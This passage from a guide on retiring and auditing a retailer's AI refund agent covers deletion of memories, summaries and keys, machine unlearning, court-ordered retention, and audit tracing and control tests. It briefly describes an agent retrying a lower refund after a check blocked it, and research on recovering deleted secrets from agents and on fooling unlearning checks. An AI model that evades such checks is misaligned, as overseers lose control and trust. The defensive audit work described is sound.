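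*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test with two otherwise identical agents. One agent saw a message containing a secret before the team deleted it, and the other never saw the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second, so guessing cannot explain the result. Removing or rebuilding every summary linked to the deleted message stopped the recovery, but the test system had a complete record of those links, which a real operator may lack.

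The safest rule is to link a summary to everything the model read while writing it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, compared this with linking only the three most similar texts. Under the narrower rule, the topics of 13 of 71 deleted secrets remained readable. The wider rule exposed none, but it removes many harmless summaries. If a summary draws on *f* messages and the operator deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the chance that the summary survives is about

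(1 − *p*)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are deleted, a summary of four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary of 100 messages has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions, but 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality of the agent's answers.

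Even after every copy of a fact is deleted, an agent may be able to infer it from related records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets. Each could be inferred from several ordinary records together, such as a contract, a company filing and a dinner booking, but not from any one of them. After they deleted every message that stated the secret, one assistant could answer questions about it in only 17.3% of cases. When they gave the same model the surviving related records, it answered correctly in 98.7%. An assistant's failure to answer may therefore mean only that its search missed the evidence. Deleting all of the old agent's conversations would remove the records that allow such inferences, so the new agent should inherit as few of them as possible.

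### Destroying encryption keys

Backups are hard to edit, so an operator can encrypt each record under its own key from the start and store the keys separately. To delete a record, the operator destroys its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups that nobody can find.

A separate key for each record does not protect against summaries, which have keys of their own. Ameur and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker every file and all current keys after the deletion of the 71 secrets. The attacker recovered 70 after ordinary deletion and 67 when each record had its own key. Their system, Linera, recovered none of these secrets for the attacker because it derives a summary's key from the keys of its sources:

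*k*(summary) = *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₙ, *s*)

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₙ are the keys of everything the model read, and *s* is a secret belonging to the summary. The software recomputes the summary's key when needed and does not store it on disk. Once the operator destroys *k*₁, nobody can compute the key of any summary that used the first message, or of any later text based on that summary.

Destroying an encryption key leaves any unencrypted copies of the data readable. In the memory program Mem0, Ameur and colleagues found that deleting a memory wrote its old text into a history table. The key may also survive. Chakraborttii and colleagues generate a signed proof each time they destroy a key, but warn that an ordinary SQLite delete command leaves the key recoverable from unused parts of the database file. They recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware. The keys must also stay out of the backups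 they protect.

### Removing data from trained weights

The refund agent has no trained weights of its own. If the retailer had fine-tuned a model on customer conversations, the simplest option would be to delete the whole model. Machine unlearning, which means removing some customers' data from a model that stays in use, is much harder.

A developer who prepares for it can remove the effect of training data from a model exactly. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate during training, then replayed the training without the unwanted examples. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. The method requires a saved version of the model from before it was trained on the unwanted data. When the unwanted examples are scattered through the training data, the method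 repeats nearly all the training.

Most other methods adjust the finished weights, which takes less computation but is less reliable. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven of them on a model with 8 billion parameters. With one method, the model's accuracy on the removed facts was 0.8%, but it rose to 15.1% after the team simulated compressing the fine-tuned weights to 4 bits, as many operators do. Their own method kept it at 4.4% but ruined the model's accuracy on the facts it should have kept. The rise after compression occurred when the fine-tuning was in a separate add-on, and it did not appear in the same form when they merged the add-on into the model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low word-for-word recall after 4-bit compression, so the rise may be avoidable. An operator should test the compressed version that it will run.

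Old versions of the model need deleting too. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares a model before and after exact removal. The attack extracted 12.0% of the deleted examples, while using the old model alone extracted 7.0%.

Methods for verifying that a model has forgotten data are less advanced than methods for removing the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides these checks into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its internal parameters. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, fooled behavioural checks in about 97% of attempts by changing only the answers of image classifiers and leaving the learned features intact. Their own check, which compares the internal activations of the old and new models, rejected over 99% of these fakes. They did not test it on language models, and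 customers of a hosted model rarely have access to its activations.

A retailer therefore cannot reliably confirm that a provider has removed its customers' data from a hosted model's weights. It is better to use the contract and account settings to keep the data out of training.

### Keeping the record without the content

The retailer must be able to show who approved a refund and whether the old credentials still work, but it must also delete customers' messages once it no longer needs them. These duties mostly concern different data. The retailer can keep manifests, approvals, grants, revocations, access events and digests, and delete the text of conversations, notes, summaries and prompts, along with their embeddings. Employees' names in the approvals are also personal data, so the records it keeps need a deletion date too.

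Qin and colleagues argue that forgetting should leave a signed record, so that an auditor can reconstruct the event after the content is gone. For the hospital message, the record would contain the message's identifier, the reason for deletion, the approver, the time, the copies the operator found, and any exceptions, but it must not repeat the message.

A retained digest still lets an auditor check whether an email that a customer produces, such as one promising a full refund, is genuine.

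However, someone can recover a short or predictable text from its digest by guessing. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion per second can check them all against the logged digest in ten seconds. "Customer prefers French" is even easier to guess. If such a digest is next to a customer number, the retailer should treat the digest as personal data.

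Whether EU data protection law applies depends on whether someone can link the data to a person. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, pseudonymised data keeps some link to an individual, whereas truly anonymised data has none and falls outside the law. The EU Court of Justice accepted on 4 September 2025 that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another, according to National Law Review's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Definition of "Personal Data"* (2025). A digest might therefore be personal data for the retailer, which has the customer list, but not for an outside witness that has no way to identify anyone. The details are unsettled. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the Board adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, but only as a draft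 for consultation.

The operator can prevent guessing by adding a random value *r* to each text before computing the digest:

*d* = *H*(*r*, text)

The operator stores *r* outside the log. As long as *r* exists, an auditor can check a customer's copy of an email against the digest. Once the operator destroys *r*, nobody can use the digest to test guesses or to check a genuine copy. A sensible time to destroy *r* is when the period for legal claims ends. The operator has to include *r* in the digests from the first entry, because it cannot replace plain digests in an append-only log later. The customer numbers in the log need similar protection.

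### When a court forbids deletion

A legal duty to preserve evidence can override a deletion plan. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that the order covered temporary chats and the output of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

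OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the company's account. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts and answers. OpenAI kept the other data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The general duty to preserve data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI continued to hold some user data dating from April to September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that, under the agreement with the news outlets, OpenAI no longer had to preserve earlier data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but still had to preserve output from certain accounts.

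Suppose the refund agent had used OpenAI's ordinary API and the retailer had retired it in July 2025. An entry in the retirement record saying "provider's copies gone after 30 days" would have been false, because a court order required OpenAI to keep them, even though the retailer had nothing to do with the case. The correct entry would have been "held under court order, next review in October". Zero data retention would have avoided the problem.

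The retailer itself can come under such a duty. If the customer with the broken lamp sues, the retailer has to keep the relevant conversation, notes and logs, and should move them to restricted storage. It can still delete other customers' data on schedule unless the duty covers that too. The check for legal duties therefore comes before disposal.

### The refund agent's retirement, line by line

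In this invented example, the retailer keeps backups for 35 days and the model provider keeps logs for 30.

| Day | Line | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New customers go to staff | A test message reaches a person |
| 7 | No open tasks | Of 14 open conversations, 11 finished and 3 have a named member of staff; no refund is pending at the payment company |
| 7 | Access suspended | Blocked test requests in all four systems |
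| 8 | Evidence preserved | An auditor opens the copies and recomputes their digests; the legal team signs a note on duties to keep data |
| 10 | Credentials revoked | A refused login with each of the four old credentials |
| 10 | Schedules and callbacks removed | An empty job list; the courier confirms that it no longer sends delivery notices to the agent |
| 11 | Data disposed of | A deletion record for each store and each destroyed key |
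| 12 | First check | Searches for every deleted identifier and 20 planted records return nothing |
| 40 | Outside copies dealt with | Dated notices from the model provider, the courier and the payment company |
| 46 | Second check | The last backup will not restore; repeated logins and searches fail |
| 47 | Record closed | Signatures from the head of refunds and the privacy officer, with a list of exceptions |

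A refused login is weak evidence that an old credential no longer works if the network was down or the request contained a mistake. The tester should first check that the same request succeeds with a valid test credential. The tester also needs copies of the old credentials, which staff should keep in a sealed store until the second check and then destroy.

While the old agent was in service, the retailer planted 20 records of invented customers with unusual details, such as a locker code of 58213. Since that agent can no longer answer questions, the tester searches its data stores directly and asks the new agent about the codes. A correct answer would show that old data had reached the new agent. The tester should read the full replies, because Saleh and colleagues found that automatic scoring could count an extraction attempt as a failure when the reply contained the secret in the wrong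 format.

A useful deletion notice lists the systems, the dates, how backups were handled, and any data the company has kept. A statement such as "We have deleted your data in line with our policy" is too vague to count as proof. The payment company will probably keep its transaction records because financial law requires it, and the retailer should record this as an exception.

The date of the second check depends on the last backup that contains the agent's data. The retailer made that backup on day 10, the night before disposal, and it expires 35 days later, on day 45. If the retailer had counted from the day the agent stopped taking customers, the check would have fallen on day 35, while the notes were still in a backup. The later date also allows time for a forgotten monthly job to run. If the logs show a refused request on day 31, staff can find the job that sent it and remove it before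 anyone signs the record.

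## Auditing the whole process

In the invented example of a retailer's refund agent, an auditor could read every record the retailer keeps and still not know whether the process ran as claimed, because the records may be false or incomplete. The auditor also needs sources that the retailer does not control, and has to cause a few harmless events to see whether anyone notices.

### From one refund back to its causes

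The customer with the broken lamp disputes the $60 refund of 18 June. The auditor starts from the payment company's transaction list, which the retailer cannot edit, and works backwards.

| Question | Where the auditor looks | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Payment company's list, then the matching action record | $60 paid at 10:42 |
| Which configuration? | Digest in the action record, then the manifest | b8e1, with a valid signature |
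| Which model? | Manifest and the identifier the provider returned | The expected name and settings; the weights remain unknown |
| Which passage? | Digests of the five passages, then the archive | "For minor damage, refund a third of the price" |
| Which tool result? | Stored result and definition e02b | "Delivered, minor damage" |
| Which grant? | Payment token and list of grants | Refunds of up to $200, not yet expired |
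| Who approved it? | Approval field, change record and grant record | Nobody approved this refund; the head of refunds approved the configuration and the grant |

The auditor also recomputes the digests and checks the log proof for the action record. In this case every check passes, and the refund followed the policy. The courier's driver had graded the damage to the box rather than the lamp, but the retailer's records do not show that, so the auditor has to ask the courier.

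One missing field can stop the trace, as in the earlier example of a log without refund amounts. Nian and colleagues would then record the policy check as undecidable rather than as compliance or violation. A log also needs to include failed attempts. If the agent first proposed $180, was blocked by an automatic check, and then tried $60, a log of only successful payments would show an ordinary refund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected.

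If a language model does the tracing, it should see the raw records without the retailer's own explanation. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), adding an earlier agent's conclusion to a report made an AI auditor far less likely to find the true origin of a problem, even though every observation in the report stayed the same.

### From one change forward to its effects

The courier's new tool description went live on 10 June at 14:35, when configuration b8e1 replaced 5d27. The auditor now wants to find every action the new description affected up to the complaint on 23 July.

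Searching the action records for b8e1 alone would miss actions taken under configuration 9c3e. The retailer created 9c3e on 1 July by rewording the agent's greeting, and it still contains the courier's description. The auditor should first search the manifests for the definition's digest, e02b, and then search the action records for every configuration that contains it. A search by date would wrongly include conversations that finished under the old configuration.

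In this example, the payment company lists 12,000 refunds for the period. The two configurations account for 11,700 and the old one for 240. The other 60 have no action record, which is a serious finding in itself. The tool reported minor damage in 400 of the 11,700. Staff compare these with the customers' photographs and find that 90 customers received too little.

The payment company's list cannot show which customers the agent wrongly refused, so the auditor also checks the action records against the email system's list of sent messages. The auditor then looks for memory notes that the agent wrote under either configuration, since these can remain after the tool description is corrected.

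### Whether rerunning a decision helps

The traces do not show why the model chose $60. Giving the same model the same input to see whether it chooses $60 again is an unreliable check.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token. The runs produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server's load varied, which changed how it rounded numbers.

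An agent makes many decisions in a row, which makes an exact repeat less likely. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that two runs agree throughout:

Pr[same run] ≤ κᴸ

where *L* is the number of decisions and κ is the highest probability that any one of them recurs. If κ is 98%, the limit is 67% for 20 decisions and 13% for 100.

Disputed decisions may be especially hard to repeat. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how much medical agents' decisions vary between identical runs. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the variation for three of four local models, but some remained for the fourth and for a hosted model. In a check of four cases, the agent's final category changed in exactly those where its urgency score varied most, which suggests that borderline decisions are the least stable. A partial refund for a damaged lamp is probably a borderline decision.

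Replay works better for someone who controls the server. With modified software, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, although a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a scheme that would reduce this slowdown by enforcing identical output only for the requests that need it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites an experiment in which over 98% of tokens recurred under fixed settings. Its own tests reproduced code exactly, but not prose. Even a 98% match could differ in the one token that sets the amount, and the retailer doesn't control its provider's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that some leading models may not accept a temperature setting.

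The stored record shows what happened even if the model would respond differently when rerun. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that keeps a digest of every prompt and response, which proves what the software sent and received. The auditor can also treat the model's recorded output as fixed and rerun the ordinary software around it, such as the date filter on policies and the $200 check.

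If the model is still available, repeated runs can add statistical evidence. Suppose the auditor reruns the lamp decision 50 times and gets $60 in 41 runs, then replaces "minor damage" with "broken" and gets $60 in only two of 50. The courier's wording probably affected the result. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) advises against reporting any effect smaller than the variation between identical reruns.

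Mahale also found that the step identified as "the cause" can depend on the rule used to find it. On a simulated chain of four steps, one rule picked the point where the outcome became settled, and another picked the step whose own choice made the most difference. The two rules picked different steps in 52 of 60 runs. For the lamp, the first rule might pick the payment call and the second the tracking result, so an audit report should specify which rule was used.

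### Testing the controls

If no faults occurred during a year, that year's records cannot show whether monitoring would have caught one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells auditors to simulate faults and check that monitoring detects them and alerts the right people in time. The guidelines also call for evidence of regular rollback tests and of how long each rollback takes.

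Three tests would cover most of the refund agent's controls. One manager should authorise them in writing and be able to stop them, but the staff who normally respond should not know the dates.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add a harmless phrase to the definition of the retailer's own "open case" tool, without approval | The software hides the tool from the model, and a named person receives both versions | The agent uses the new text, nobody answers the alert, or someone approves the change without asking where it came from |
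| Request a return to a configuration that the auditor picks, on a copy of the agent | The digest matches the old manifest, part of the test set passes, and revoked keys stay revoked | Staff restore only the model's name, or an old key works again |
| Have staff retire a test agent, then try its old credentials | All four systems refuse them, while a valid test credential works | Any old credential works, or a refresh token still obtains a new access token |

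A rollback may be impossible because the provider has retired the old model. In that case, the operator should get credit only if it already knew this and has tested an alternative.

The test agent should look like any other in the registry, because staff who recognize it as a test may retire it with unusual care. The auditor should try the agent's credentials after its short-lived tokens are due to expire, and again some weeks later.

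The first test covers only changed definitions. To test for changed behaviour, the auditor can make a test copy of the tracking tool return "delivered" for a damaged parcel and see whether the next contract test catches it.

### How many changes to check

Suppose the retailer failed to record 2% of its changes. If an auditor draws *n* changes at random from a source that includes the unrecorded ones, the chance of finding at least one is

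*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

With *n* = 149, this is 95%. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses the same formula to plan its tests. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of detecting a violation: 59 if the violation rate is 5%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

Common audit samples are smaller. A table from HUD, the US housing department, sets minimums of 25 to 65 items because it is designed to detect failure rates of 5% or 10%. If 2% of changes are missing, a sample of 25 has a 40% chance of revealing at least one, and a sample of 65 has a 73% chance. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on change control call for a "representative sample" and let the auditor choose its size.

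The source of an audit sample matters more than its size, because even an auditor who reads every entry in the change log can't find a change that is missing from it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, an auditor who suspects unrecorded sales should likewise start from shipping documents rather than the sales ledger.

For the refund agent, suitable sources include the cloud host's deployment logs, the identity provider's events, the payment company's history of permission changes, and copies of tool definitions that an outsider fetches every day. The auditor samples changes from these sources and looks for each one in the change log. The sources may not show a model change that the provider never announced, so the auditor also needs the results of the statistical tests on the model.

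As with the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, a table for accountants, gives a limit of 2.0% for 150 items with no failures and 3.2% with one.

If the retailer made only 300 changes last year, software can compare all of them with the log. Sampling is then more useful for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether the approver saw the actual difference. The auditor should count missing evidence of an approval as a failure unless other evidence proves the approval, because otherwise the retailer could improve its result by losing its worst records.

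### Measures that are easy to flatter

Audits happen occasionally, so an operator should report a few measures in between. Each one can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | Definition | How to make it look good | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tied to a manifest | Actions with a valid, complete manifest ÷ all actions | Count only the actions in the agent's own log | Take the total from the payment company and other outside systems |
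| Time to detect an unapproved change | From the change going live to the first alert | Leave out changes that nobody detected | Plant changes at known times and report how many went unnoticed |
| Time to revoke all access | From the order to the last system's refusal | Stop the clock when the identity provider disables the agent | Try every credential |
| Orphaned identities | Number that can still sign in on the reporting date | Search few systems, or make one manager the owner of everything | Report the systems searched, and ask owners what each agent does |

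If the payment company lists 4,000 refunds and the agent's log contains only 3,600, all with manifests, the retailer could report that 100% of refunds have manifests, but the correct figure is 90%. Similarly, if staff notice only eight of ten planted changes, each within five minutes, a report that staff detect changes within five minutes is true only of those eight.

The number of orphaned identities can also mislead, because it can rise when auditing improves. It may go from 3 to 20 because the retailer has finally compared its registry, running agents and valid credentials properly. A manager judged on that number alone has a reason to avoid making the comparison.

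### Who should do the audit

| | Internal review | Customer audit | Independent certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Widest, including live systems and old credentials | Whatever the contract allows | An agreed scope and period |
| Independence | Lowest, since reviewer and team share an employer | Higher, though the customer has its own interests | Potentially highest, but the operator usually pays |
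| Cost | Mainly staff time | Repeated for each customer | A large fee, but many customers can use one report |

A customer here is a business that relies on the agent, such as a lamp maker that pays the retailer to handle its returns. The customer can choose its own sample and active tests if it negotiated the right to do so. A small firm may have to accept a certificate instead.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year and in response to significant changes. A companion document, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), tells auditors to check a provider's list of models against its training and deployment logs. The retailer cannot make this check itself, but it can ask its provider for the result.

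Certificates differ in how much an outsider has checked. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR for AI. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 1 as a self-assessment without a third-party audit. *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists three parts for the next level: an outside certificate for the company's AI management system, a questionnaire the company completes about its controls, and a score for that questionnaire. An announcement by the alliance describes the scoring service as "AI-driven". Such a score can expose a vague answer, but it cannot show whether a retired agent's key still works.

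Few results are public so far. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2, and BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* describes Andesite as only the third. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the registry has also begun to identify providers whose agents have passed a third-party assessment against a separate standard, AIUC-1. An assessment of the agent is closer to what its buyer needs than a certificate for the whole company.

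Even an outside auditor may not be independent. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence and sent clients to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies this, saying that its materials are standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Either way, a buyer should ask who chose the auditor, who drew the sample, and whether anyone tested if the old credentials still worked.
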